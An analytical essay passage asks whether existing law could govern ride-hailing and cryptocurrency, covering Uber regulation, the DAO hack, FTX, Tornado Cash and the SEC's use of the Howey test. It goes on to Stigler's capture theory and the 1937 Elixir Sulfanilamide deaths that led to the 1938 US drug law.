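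Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, while about ten others had reached the stage of consultations or work plans (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Unions say some governments intend to use the occasion to weaken existing protections (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). No government had voted against the directive, and only Germany had abstained (Thoughts of European 2026, *Zero for 27*). The delay looks more like reluctance than inability, especially as four countries met the deadline, but drivers elsewhere are still waiting for the directive's protections.

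Some regulators have acted without the directive. In August 2026, when the Netherlands had not yet adopted the new rules, the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

### Could a local authority judge an app?

London is the best test of whether a local licensing body could assess an app. Its transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019. By the second refusal, it had found that unauthorised drivers could put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Ratings and tracking had not prevented this. Uber tightened its checks, and in September 2020 a magistrate found it fit to hold a licence. The claim that local regulators could not understand or control such a service failed, although many American cities lost the power to regulate ride-hailing.

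The claim that the existing rules were unfit was **partly right**. Fixed numbers of taxis and the old division between hailed and booked cars could not last in most American cities once passengers had an alternative. But requirements for permits, background checks and insurance survived in new forms, and New York even brought back limits on numbers. Uber had become too popular to ban, but in August 2018, three years after the "de Blasio" button, the city stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences and ordered minimum pay for drivers.

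The broader claim that courts and legislatures could not govern ride-hailing was also wrong. They decided whether Uber was a transport company and what it owed its drivers, mostly by applying laws older than the app. But they were slow, and a driver who left the business before the 2021 British ruling may have got little from it.

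## Were existing financial laws unworkable for cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin, which began running in January 2009, has no company behind it to sue, whereas Barcelona's taxi drivers could sue Uber because it was a company with staff, money and an address. If a court shut down one computer on Bitcoin's network, the others would keep working.

Two claims about cryptocurrency and the law are easy to confuse. The first is that no state can govern a payment network without an operator. The second, made mostly by companies, is that American securities law does not suit digital tokens because Congress wrote it in the 1930s for shares and bonds. The claims need separate tests because a state might catch every fraudster and still have rules that honest traders cannot follow.

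### Money without an operator

A bank transfer depends on a bank's record of who owns what. Bitcoin replaces that record with a *blockchain*, a ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers. Computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments, and the others check it. Only someone with the secret key to an account can spend from it, and no single participant can undo a past payment.

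Timothy May, a retired physicist, had predicted something like this in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988). He expected that people would soon do business without learning each other's legal names, and that this would "alter completely the nature of government regulation", including the power to tax. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, was more cautious, hoping only for "a new territory of freedom for several years" in a mailing-list post, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008). Nakamoto wrote there that governments could shut down a network like Napster, but that Gnutella and others without a centre were holding out.

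Some cryptocurrency enthusiasts later went further and adopted the slogan "code is law", which they took to mean that whatever a program allows is legitimate and that courts should not interfere. The law professor Lawrence Lessig had used the phrase in 1999 to make a different point, that software restricts what people can do, much as law does, so citizens should care who writes it.

### The DAO theft of 2016

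Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also runs *smart contracts*, which are programs that hold money and pay it out automatically. The DAO was an investment fund built from them. In spring 2016 it sold tokens for about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth some $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and would share the returns. Under the fund's terms, its code overrode any plain-English description of it.

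The code was faulty because it paid members who withdrew money before reducing their balances. On 17 June somebody used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, or 30% of the fund. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was legally his because the contract had allowed him to take it.

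Fortune (2016) noted that there was no controlling authority that could simply return the money. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said that neither it nor any other single body could decide what to do (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). Developers instead offered new software that moved the DAO's ether to a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. The change took effect on 20 July, and *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners had adopted it. Opponents kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the ether taken from the DAO.

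Most of Ethereum's users therefore did not accept the code as final once it had cost them enough money. The reversal is weaker evidence about what states can do, because no court or regulator ordered it. But it shows that a network without an operator still depends on the people who write its software and run its computers, and that enough of them agreed within five weeks to move somebody else's money.

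### Is it fraud to do what the code allows?

American prosecutors have since charged several people who exploited faulty programs, with varied results. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran a validator, one of the computers that now add transactions to Ethereum. In April 2023 they baited automated trading programs with attractive transactions, then used a flaw in the software connecting traders to validators to take about $25 million in 12 seconds. A jury could not agree on a verdict, and in November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) explains that wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and Clarke found that prosecutors had not proved one. She described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

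A month earlier, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering for taking more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. His defence was that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*).

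Clarke's ruling is the closest that "code is law" has recently come to winning in court, but it is narrow. She did not decide whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. Congress can define a new offence if it wants to punish such schemes even when nobody lies.

### FTX and the law of fraud

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm spend their deposits. The Bahamas extradited him to New York, where a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year after the collapse. He received a 25-year sentence. The main charge was wire fraud, which Congress made a federal crime in 1952. The jurors could find that he had taken customers' money and lied about it without deciding what a cryptocurrency is.

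FTX was an easy case for the law because it was the kind of intermediary that Bitcoin's inventor had meant to do without. The case shows that cryptocurrency businesses are not beyond the law, but it is little evidence of how well the law can govern a network that nobody runs.

The conviction also came after the money was gone. Japan had protected customers better by requiring exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, a rule that stockbrokers have long followed. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary began withdrawing their money in February 2023, three months after the collapse. Most other customers waited more than two years, and their claims were set at the dollar value of their holdings in November 2022, although the price of bitcoin had since risen several-fold.

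### Could a government sanction a program?

Tornado Cash is a much harder test of existing law. It is a *mixer*, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users deposit fixed amounts, such as 10 ether, into a common pool. Each user later withdraws the same amount to a new account by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the pools, so nobody can change them or switch them off.

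In August 2022 the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that users had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including hundreds of millions of dollars stolen by North Korean hackers. But that figure was close to the mixer's entire turnover, and the analytics firm Elliptic could identify only about $1.5 billion as the proceeds of crime. After the sanctions, the mixer's website went offline, and the researcher Anders Brownworth and three colleagues found an immediate and lasting fall in its use, though its smart contracts still worked for anyone willing to use them.

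Six users sued, and Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, paid for the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The 1977 sanctions statute allows the government to block foreigners' "property". The judges reasoned that a person can own property and keep others from using it, but that nobody could do either with a program that anyone could use and no one could change. They said updating the statute was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

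Governments had more success against the people who built mixers:

- **Alexey Pertsev.** A Dutch court convicted this Tornado Cash developer of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months. He appealed.
- **Roman Storm.** In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.
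- **Roman Sterlingov.** He ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer with an operator who took custody of users' coins. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction and accepted the forensic evidence that tied him to the service (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

Storm's case is the most troubling of these, because he could not have stopped criminals from using the pools after 2020. Prosecutors replied that he had continued to run and profit from the website most people used to reach the pools. If courts uphold that distinction between publishing software and running a service, developers can avoid liability by publishing a program and then leaving it alone, as PGP's author did with his encryption software.

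### How far could states reach?

May expected untraceable transactions, but Bitcoin's ledger is public. Investigators can follow coins from one account to the next until somebody sells them through an exchange that records its customers' names. In 2022 American agents seized bitcoin worth $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex six years earlier. Tax authorities also use exchanges' records. After a court order in 2017, Coinbase gave the Internal Revenue Service data on about 13,000 customers.

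China tried to do more by banning mining in 2021. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that the country's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from about a third in June to almost nothing in July, but was above a fifth again by September. Some miners had probably hidden for a while and then resumed. The rest of the network kept running in other countries.

The claim that no state can govern a network without an operator was therefore **partly right**. Governments could not stop Bitcoin or the Tornado Cash contracts. They also had little power over thieves protected by another state. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. But most people buy cryptocurrency from companies, and governments have made those companies identify customers, report to tax authorities and hand over records.

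### What is the Howey test?

An American company that sells securities to the public must normally register the sale with the SEC, the securities regulator, and publish its accounts, plans and risks. The Securities Act of 1933 defines a security with a long list that includes shares, bonds and "investment contracts", but it does not say what an investment contract is.

The Supreme Court defined "investment contract" in 1946, in a case about a Florida orange grove. The W. J. Howey Company had sold strips of the grove, mostly to people from elsewhere, and offered to farm the land for them, so it was in effect selling shares in a fruit business. The Court held that an arrangement is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

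Kik, a Canadian messaging company, had run out of other ways to raise money when it sold a new digital currency called Kin in 2017. The sale raised about $100 million, roughly half from wealthy investors and half from the public. The SEC sued, and in September 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that Kik had sold an investment contract without registering it.

| Part of the test | The orange grove | Kin |
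|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Buyers paid for strips of land | Buyers paid in dollars or ether |
| Common enterprise | Howey pooled the fruit and divided the proceeds | Kik pooled the money and spent it on its business |
| Expectation of profit | Howey advertised the returns | Kik's chief executive said that Kin would gain value if demand grew |
| Efforts of others | Howey's staff grew and sold the fruit | Kik promised to build the services in which people could spend Kin |

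Kik replied that people would buy Kin to spend, much as they buy tokens at a fairground, but when Kik sold it, there was very little to spend it on. The judge rejected Kik's other argument, that the test was too vague to warn anybody. The company paid a $5 million penalty.

The SEC (2017) had already applied the test to the DAO's tokens and concluded that they were securities. It said that the economic realities of a sale mattered, whatever technology the seller used. This reasoning is persuasive for a company raising money from the public, because buyers of Kin needed to know about Kik's finances for the same reason that buyers of Kik's shares would have.

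Securities law is harder to apply to a token after its first sale. If Howey had stopped farming, its customers would simply have owned land. A token's value may likewise depend at first on a company's promises and later on a network that no company controls, and the Howey test does not specify when that change happens. Even when a token counts as a security, the rules assume that somebody can file accounts for it and that customers trade through brokers on a separate exchange. A cryptocurrency exchange usually deals with its customers directly and holds their coins. People also use tokens to pay a network's fees, and they do not want to hire a broker to do so.

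### Coinbase asks for rules

In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write new rules, calling the existing framework "fundamentally incompatible" with how digital securities work. It listed dozens of questions that it said could not be answered under the current rules. Coinbase was objecting to the rules, and by asking the SEC to write better ones, it assumed that the agency was able to do so.

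The SEC took almost a year and a half to answer the petition, and in the meantime it sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange. When it refused the petition in December 2023, it gave its reasons in one paragraph: it disagreed that existing law was unworkable, it had other priorities, and it wanted to learn more before acting.

Coinbase challenged the refusal in the Third Circuit appeals court in Philadelphia. On 13 January 2025 Judge Thomas Ambro held that the SEC had explained too little for a court to tell whether it had considered the problem. The court ordered the agency to explain itself adequately but declined to order new rules, because agencies have wide discretion over how to spend their time. Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed with the result but was harsher on the SEC. He thought that the old rules fitted the technology badly and that the SEC was punishing companies without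 having told them how to comply.

In March 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the SEC's lawsuit against Coinbase proceed, writing that the disputed transactions "fall comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years. Her ruling doesn't contradict Bibas's opinion, since the law can clearly cover a business and still require things that the business has no practical way to do.

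### Ripple and the problem of resale

The SEC sued Ripple, a payments company, in December 2020 over its sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's direct sales to institutions, worth about $729 million, were investment contracts. She ruled that its sales through exchanges, worth about $757 million, were not, because buyers there could not tell whether their money was going to Ripple or another seller and so had no reason to rely on a promise from Ripple.

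Under the ruling, securities law protected professional investors but not the general public, which is nearly the reverse of what the law is for. Less than three weeks later, Jed Rakoff, a judge in the same courthouse, refused to follow the ruling in a case against Terraform Labs. He reasoned that a company's public promises can lead people to expect profits wherever they buy its tokens.

An appeals court would normally have settled the disagreement. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in August 2024, and both sides appealed. In August 2025, the SEC, under new leadership, and Ripple dropped their appeals, which left the penalty and the two conflicting rulings in place.

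### What changed after 2024?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, said that most tokens were securities. President Trump had promised to support the industry. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase five weeks after he took office in January 2025, although no statute had changed.

Congress did act on *stablecoins*, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Terraform's stablecoin relied on an algorithm instead of a reserve to hold that price, and its collapse in May 2022 destroyed about $40 billion. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers to get a licence and hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins. Under the act, issuers may not pay interest, and coins from licensed issuers are not securities. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule on who may issue and sell stablecoins, according to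 the law firm MoFo.

For other tokens, the agencies acted first. On 17 March 2026 the SEC (2026) published an interpretation that sorts tokens into five categories, and the CFTC, the futures regulator, said it would apply its own statute in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026) reports that the SEC classed four of them as "not securities": digital commodities, collectibles, tools and stablecoins. Only digital securities, such as a company share in token form, are securities in themselves.

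The interpretation keeps the Howey test but separates the token from the promises that come with it. Oranges and land are not securities, but Howey's package of land and farming was. A company can therefore still break the law by selling a digital commodity with a promise to make it valuable.

On 18 August the SEC (2026) proposed Regulation Crypto Assets to deal with those promises. A new project could raise up to $5 million over four years without full registration, and an issuer could raise up to $75 million in any 12 months under another exemption (Orrick's *SEC proposes tailored securities offering framework for digital asset investment contracts* (2026)). Kik's sales would have exceeded the $75 million limit by about $25 million. The proposal also addresses the Howey test's failure to specify when an investment contract ends. An issuer could certify that its contract had "ceased to exist"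 once it had finished, or permanently stopped, the work it had promised. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) notes that the SEC could dispute the certificate, and that states would lose their registration powers over these tokens but could still prosecute fraud.

The law firm Reed Smith reads the SEC's proposal as an admission that the old framework was badly suited to cryptocurrency, which seems right (*SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”*, 2026). Another firm, Dechert (2026), reports the SEC's view that the existing requirements had driven some issuers abroad. But the agency proposed to fix the problem using exemption powers Congress had given it in the 1990s, so it could have tried the same thing when Coinbase asked.

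### The Clarity Act and the CFTC

The largest gap concerns trading. The CFTC can prosecute fraud when people buy a commodity outright, but it cannot license the exchanges where they buy it. If bitcoin and ether are commodities, no federal agency has full authority over the exchanges that sell them. The Clarity Act, which the House passed in July 2025, would give most of that authority to the CFTC.

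On 15 September 2026 a motion to take up the Clarity Act failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it. Democrats had long objected that the bill would not stop the president and his family from profiting from their cryptocurrency businesses. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) called the vote a "stinging defeat". However, the vote was procedural, and the bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026)).

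The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, had told his staff in August to explore rules under the agency's existing powers in case the bill stalled (Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026)), and the agency made a proposal in October. His August plan was to let exchanges register as "crypto asset markets" and offer trading with borrowed money (Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026)). The CFTC has much more authority over such leveraged trades than over ordinary purchases, so an exchange might come under federal supervision by offering its customers a riskier product.

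### Europe's purpose-built law

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation (MiCA) leaves tokens that work like shares or bonds under existing securities law and creates new rules for most others, rather than expanding old definitions to cover them. The European Commission proposed it in September 2020, and it applied in full from 30 December 2024.

Under MiCA, anyone offering a token must publish a document describing it and is liable if the document is misleading. Regulators do not have to approve the document in advance, except for some stablecoins. If a token has no identifiable issuer, as with bitcoin, an exchange that lists it must provide the document, which solves one of the problems Coinbase had complained about. Exchanges need a licence from one member state, which lets them operate throughout the EU, and must keep customers' assets separate from their own. Stablecoin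 issuers also need a licence, as well as reserves. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not get a licence, and big exchanges stopped selling its coin to Europeans by the end of March 2025.

MiCA is good evidence that a legislature can write workable law for these companies, but it took more than four years, and enforcement is uneven. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta's regulator had licensed an exchange without resolving some important concerns. Two months later the French, Italian and Austrian regulators asked for central supervision of the biggest firms. MiCA also exempts fully decentralised services that have no intermediary, so it leaves the problem of Tornado Cash unsolved.

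### Adaptable law, or whatever the administration wants?

On one reading of the American record, old law proved adaptable. The Howey test, which judges devised in a case about orange groves, could be sensibly applied to Kik and the DAO, and fraud law covered FTX. The SEC's 2026 interpretation still relies on Howey, and the agency's existing powers allowed it to write exemptions.

The opposite reading is that the test is so flexible that the administration in power can interpret it however it wants. Under the same statute, the SEC sued Coinbase in 2023 for operating as an unregistered exchange and dropped the case in 2025. MoFo's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) describes nearly a decade in which the agency regulated mainly through informal guidance and enforcement. A company that followed the SEC's advice in 2023 would have spent a great deal complying with rules that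 the agency's later leadership regards as a mistake.

The record supports the first reading for companies that raise money by selling tokens. Judges have mostly ruled against such companies, and neither administration has said that Howey does not apply to them. The record supports the second reading for trading between later buyers, where Torres and Rakoff disagreed and the SEC changed its mind. Courts limit how far an agency can go, since they have not had to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute since 2024, and private investors can still sue. But a court can correct the SEC's view only if somebody brings a case, and the SEC gave up the best opportunity for that when it dropped its appeals.

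The claim that existing securities law did not fit cryptocurrency **held in part**, because the law suited fundraising but not exchanges or networks without an issuer. The broader claim that existing institutions could not write better rules **failed** in Europe. In the United States, the SEC chose for years not to change its rules, and the Senate's vote on the Clarity Act reflects a political dispute more than difficulty in understanding tokens. The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, still considers legislation indispensable because a future commission could withdraw his interpretation without asking Congress.

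## Who makes the claim, and does their interest predict whether it is true?

Coinbase had an obvious reason to say that securities law did not fit cryptocurrency, because the SEC could have used that law to shut down much of Coinbase's business. The claim was still partly right. Officials, scientists and campaigners have made similar claims with much less money at stake, so we can check whether theirs were true more often.

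Established businesses make the claim too. In 1982 Jack Valenti, the American film studios' chief lobbyist, told Congress that the video recorder was as dangerous to film producers as the Boston Strangler, a serial killer, was to a woman alone at home. The studios argued that copyright law could not protect them when millions of people could record films from television, and they asked for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. They were also suing Sony under copyright law, and in 1984 they lost in the Supreme Court by one vote. Home video then gave the studios a new source of profit, as Technology Liberation Front's *Technological Mad Libs* (2017) points out. The studios had misjudged their own interests in asking for protection they did not need.

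Walter Campbell, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wanted more power for his agency. In 1937, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, he said federal drug law was inadequate.

| Claimant | What they called unfit | Reason given | Remedy sought | Who would gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbents:** film studios, 1982 | Copyright law | Millions of people could copy at home | A royalty on recorders and tapes | The studios | Rules: failed |
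| **Incumbents:** power companies and reactor makers, 1950s | Liability law and private insurance | The worst accident would cost too much | A limit on liability and a government guarantee | The industry | Rules: held in part |
| **New entrant:** Uber, 2013 | Local taxi licensing | Captured regulators, outdated rules | Separate, lighter rules | Uber and its passengers | Rules: held in part. Local agencies, courts and legislatures: failed |
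| **New entrant:** Coinbase, 2022 | Securities law | Congress wrote it for shares and bonds | New SEC rules | Cryptocurrency exchanges | Rules: held in part |
| **Official seeking powers:** Hoover, 1923 | The Radio Act of 1912 | Emergencies could not wait for Congress | Wider powers | His department and established stations | Rules: held in part |
| **Official seeking powers:** Campbell, 1937 | The drug law of 1906 | Companies could sell untested drugs | Proof of safety before sale | His agency and patients | Rules: held |
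| **Officials opposing powers:** Greenspan, Rubin and Levitt, 1998 | The CFTC and its statute | Doubtful authority; dealers would move to London | No CFTC rules on swaps | Swap dealers | Agencies: failed |
| **Official opposing powers:** Judge Wilkinson, 1997 | Liability for users' posts | Too many complaints to investigate | Immunity | Online services | Courts: untested |
| **Scientists and executives:** the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, 1946 | Inspection of national programmes | Inspectors could not judge intentions | An international owner | Every country, if it worked | Separate states: held in part |
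| **Scholars:** Johnson and Post, 1996 | National law online | Borders meant little to a network | Self-government online | Users and online companies | Separate states: mostly failed, but held in part for serious cybercrime |
| **Campaigner:** Barlow, 1994 | Copyright law | Copies cost nothing | Earning money from performance and service instead | People who copy | Rules: failed on the predicted collapse, held on copying by individuals |
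| **Campaigner:** Hughes, 1993 | Government control of encryption | Nobody can recall published software | None needed | People who want privacy | Governments: held for determined users, failed for most others |
| **Campaigner:** May, 1988 | Government control of money | Nobody would know who was paying | None needed | People who want privacy, including criminals | Separate states: held in part |

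Three of the four industry claims held at least in part, and so did seven of the eight other claims that anyone has tested. That count is generous, because it includes Johnson and Post, most of whose predictions failed. The only claim that held without qualification came from Campbell, an official who wanted more power for his own agency. What a claim called unfit is a better guide to whether it held than who made it. Claims about existing rules were usually at least partly right, while claims about agencies and courts mostly failed or went untested.

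Thirteen cases cannot prove much, however. If each of the four industry claims had an even chance of being at least partly right, three or more would turn out that way about 31% of the time. The verdicts are also judgements, and changing the one on Uber would cut the industry's score from three in four to two. Some cases aren't independent either, since Hughes and May were both cypherpunks and shared most of their ideas.

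### Stigler and Olson on self-interest

The Chicago economist Stigler gave the best-known theory of why businesses would make such claims in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. An industry could ask the government for cash, but it would have to share it with every newcomer, so it usually prefers a limit on entry. For example, the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

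According to Stigler, voters put up with this because, as Mancur Olson had described in 1965, a small group of producers organises more easily than a large number of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives ten companies $10 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar.

Stigler tested his theory on a new technology, the lorry. By the early 1930s lorries were taking freight from the railways, and every American state limited their weight, officially to prevent damage to roads. Stigler found that states allowed heavier lorries where more farmers owned them and where railway journeys were longer, so that lorries competed less with trains. States with better roads also had higher limits, as the official reason would suggest. But for six-wheel lorries the link with road quality was too weak to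 distinguish from chance, while the link with railway journeys remained. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly. They allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

The theory predicts that established companies will call for new law against their competitors and that newcomers will call the old law obsolete. It doesn't predict whether either is right. An interested party can be right, and it often knows the facts best. Defenders of existing institutions have interests too. The *Chicago Tribune* wanted a court to extend property law to radio because it owned the station that would benefit, and the SEC was defending its own authority when it told Coinbase that securities law was workable.

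The reactor industry's claim that insurers could not cover the worst accident was both self-serving and correct. A few companies stood to gain a great deal from a limit on liability, while the cost fell on taxpayers and on whoever might live near a future accident. Congress passed the limit easily, as Olson would have expected. The industry's interest is easier to see in the remedy, which limited what victims could recover, than in its account of the problem.

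Uber's case fits the theory in two ways. The company complained that regulation benefited taxi owners, and it then obtained favourable rules of its own. It was right about the taxi owners but wrong to claim that local regulators could not cope, as London's regulators later showed.

Stigler also overstated his case. An article in ProMarket, a magazine published by the research centre named after him, acknowledges this. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit him with discrediting the idea that regulation arises only to serve the public, which is a more modest conclusion than his own. His colleague Sam Peltzman later offered a softer version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may make people safer and still favour large companies, which can better afford to comply. A benefit to the industry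 is therefore poor evidence that the public did not need the rule.

### Is general-purpose law usually enough?

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, uses Stigler's theory to argue against most technology-specific laws. He thinks courts can usually manage with general-purpose law, such as fraud, negligence and contract. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He calls the fear a "moral panic", the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm that exaggerates a threat. In his view, the resulting laws entrench big companies, which can afford to comply and supply the technical advice lawmakers need. In 2025 Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi because of the state's age-check law.

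He also argues that such laws are hard to repeal and age badly. An American hacking statute from the 1980s arguably made it a crime to break an employer's rules about using a work computer, a result that became absurd once nearly everybody had a work computer. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, in the case of a policeman who searched a number-plate database for private reasons. Dickinson accepts that new law is sometimes necessary, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

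Dickinson's history begins with the printing press. The Catholic Church at first welcomed it as a "divine art", but after Martin Luther's ideas spread in print, the Church required approval for new books and drew up a list of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before publication. These were overreactions by modern standards, but they don't show that older law was sufficient. Dickinson explains that the Crown could not rely on punishing authors afterwards, because by then their pamphlets had already spread. Older law did therefore fail to do what the Crown wanted, and the objection to censorship is that the Crown was wrong to want to suppress the pamphlets.

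His examples from popular reading are better evidence of panic. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were causing a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 a Senate subcommittee investigated whether comic books turned children into criminals, and publishers adopted a strict code because they feared federal regulation. Congress never passed such a law, so the case shows that the threat of legislation can be enough to restrict what people read. It is little evidence of what courts can handle, because nobody had established that comics caused any harm.

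Elevators did kill people, which makes them a fairer test. Courts applied ordinary negligence law to them without much difficulty, but this did not always help the injured. In New York in 1880, a man who had fallen down a shaft lost his case because he could not show why the door was open. In Wisconsin in 1895, a claim against a manufacturer failed because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. Courts took decades to abandon the contract requirement, but the change supports Dickinson's view that the common law adapts.

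State legislatures meanwhile required safety clutches and automatic doors. Some of their other rules look like favours to particular workers. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. Minnesota required licensed operators in its larger cities, which Dickinson suggests must have pleased the operators' union. But the statute dates from April 1901, and in May 1902 the newspaper he cites described licensing as the union's next move. The union wanted licences, but the article doesn't show that it got the statute passed. Dickinson also does not compare accidents before and after the safety laws, so his account cannot show whether negligence law alone would have protected passengers equally well.

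### The elixir of 1937

Dickinson himself argues that legislatures and agencies "may be structurally incapable" of catching up with technology. He supports this by quoting Marchant, who wrote in 2020 that existing agencies lack the "legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. Thierer (2022) shares this low opinion of agencies, but he and Marchant turn to soft law, while Dickinson would rely on the courts.

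A legislature can give an agency the authority and money to hire experts. But many people may be hurt before it does, and courts can fail to prevent that, as they did in American medicine before 1938.

Sulfanilamide was a new drug that worked against streptococcal infections and was safe as a tablet or powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, so its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests. A federal agent who visited the company told his chief that it apparently threw drugs together and sold whatever didn't explode, according to Time's *Medicine*.

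The company sent out 633 shipments in September. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105, and many of the dead were children with sore throats. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and together with state and local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because of a lucky choice of name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not, so the name was misleading. Had the company called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

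General-purpose law did apply. Victims' families sued, and Time reported the following year that they had collected more than $150,000, or about $1,400 for each death. The FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records one federal prosecution, in which the owner pleaded guilty and paid a $9,300 fine. But the company had not tested the medicine despite the risk of a lawsuit, and no judge could have ordered every drug company to test its drugs before selling them.

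Campbell had wanted a stronger law for years. The FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, says that the bill had been stuck in Congress for five years when the deaths caused a public outcry. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. The new law required companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. Ballentine credits this system with saving the United States from a disaster like the one in Germany and Britain, where the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. She worked for the FDA's public affairs office, so she had an interest too, but the medical history confirms that the old law did not require safety tests.

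The 1938 Act also provides some support for Dickinson. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that lawmakers adopted animal testing in haste and that drug development has been stuck with it ever since, although animals predict human reactions poorly. Congress did not make clear that companies could use other methods until December 2022. That is a drawback of writing a testing method into law, but it has to be weighed against the deaths that testing prevented. Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal.

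### What famous cases leave out

Dickinson chose printing, comics and elevators as examples. Someone who chose medicines and reactors would probably think general-purpose law dangerously slow. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) compares recent books on governing technology, including one that draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and another that draws on aviation and atomic energy. Crootof and Ard warn that studying one technology at a time gives incomplete answers. Comparing several helps, but the answer still depends on which ones a writer selects.

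Famous cases are also unusual. When a court fits a machine into existing law, as the English judges did with telex, few people outside the legal profession hear about it. Suppose existing institutions coped easily with 90 out of 100 new technologies and failed with five of the other ten, which were controversial. A historian who studied only those ten would conclude that institutions fail half the time, when the true figure was 5%. Some failures also go unrecorded, because victims may not know what hurt them or be able to afford a lawyer.

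Predictions are subject to the same bias. People still quote Barlow because he expected copyright to collapse. A lawyer who said in 1994 that copyright law would need several amendments would have been closer to the truth, but nobody would remember the prediction.

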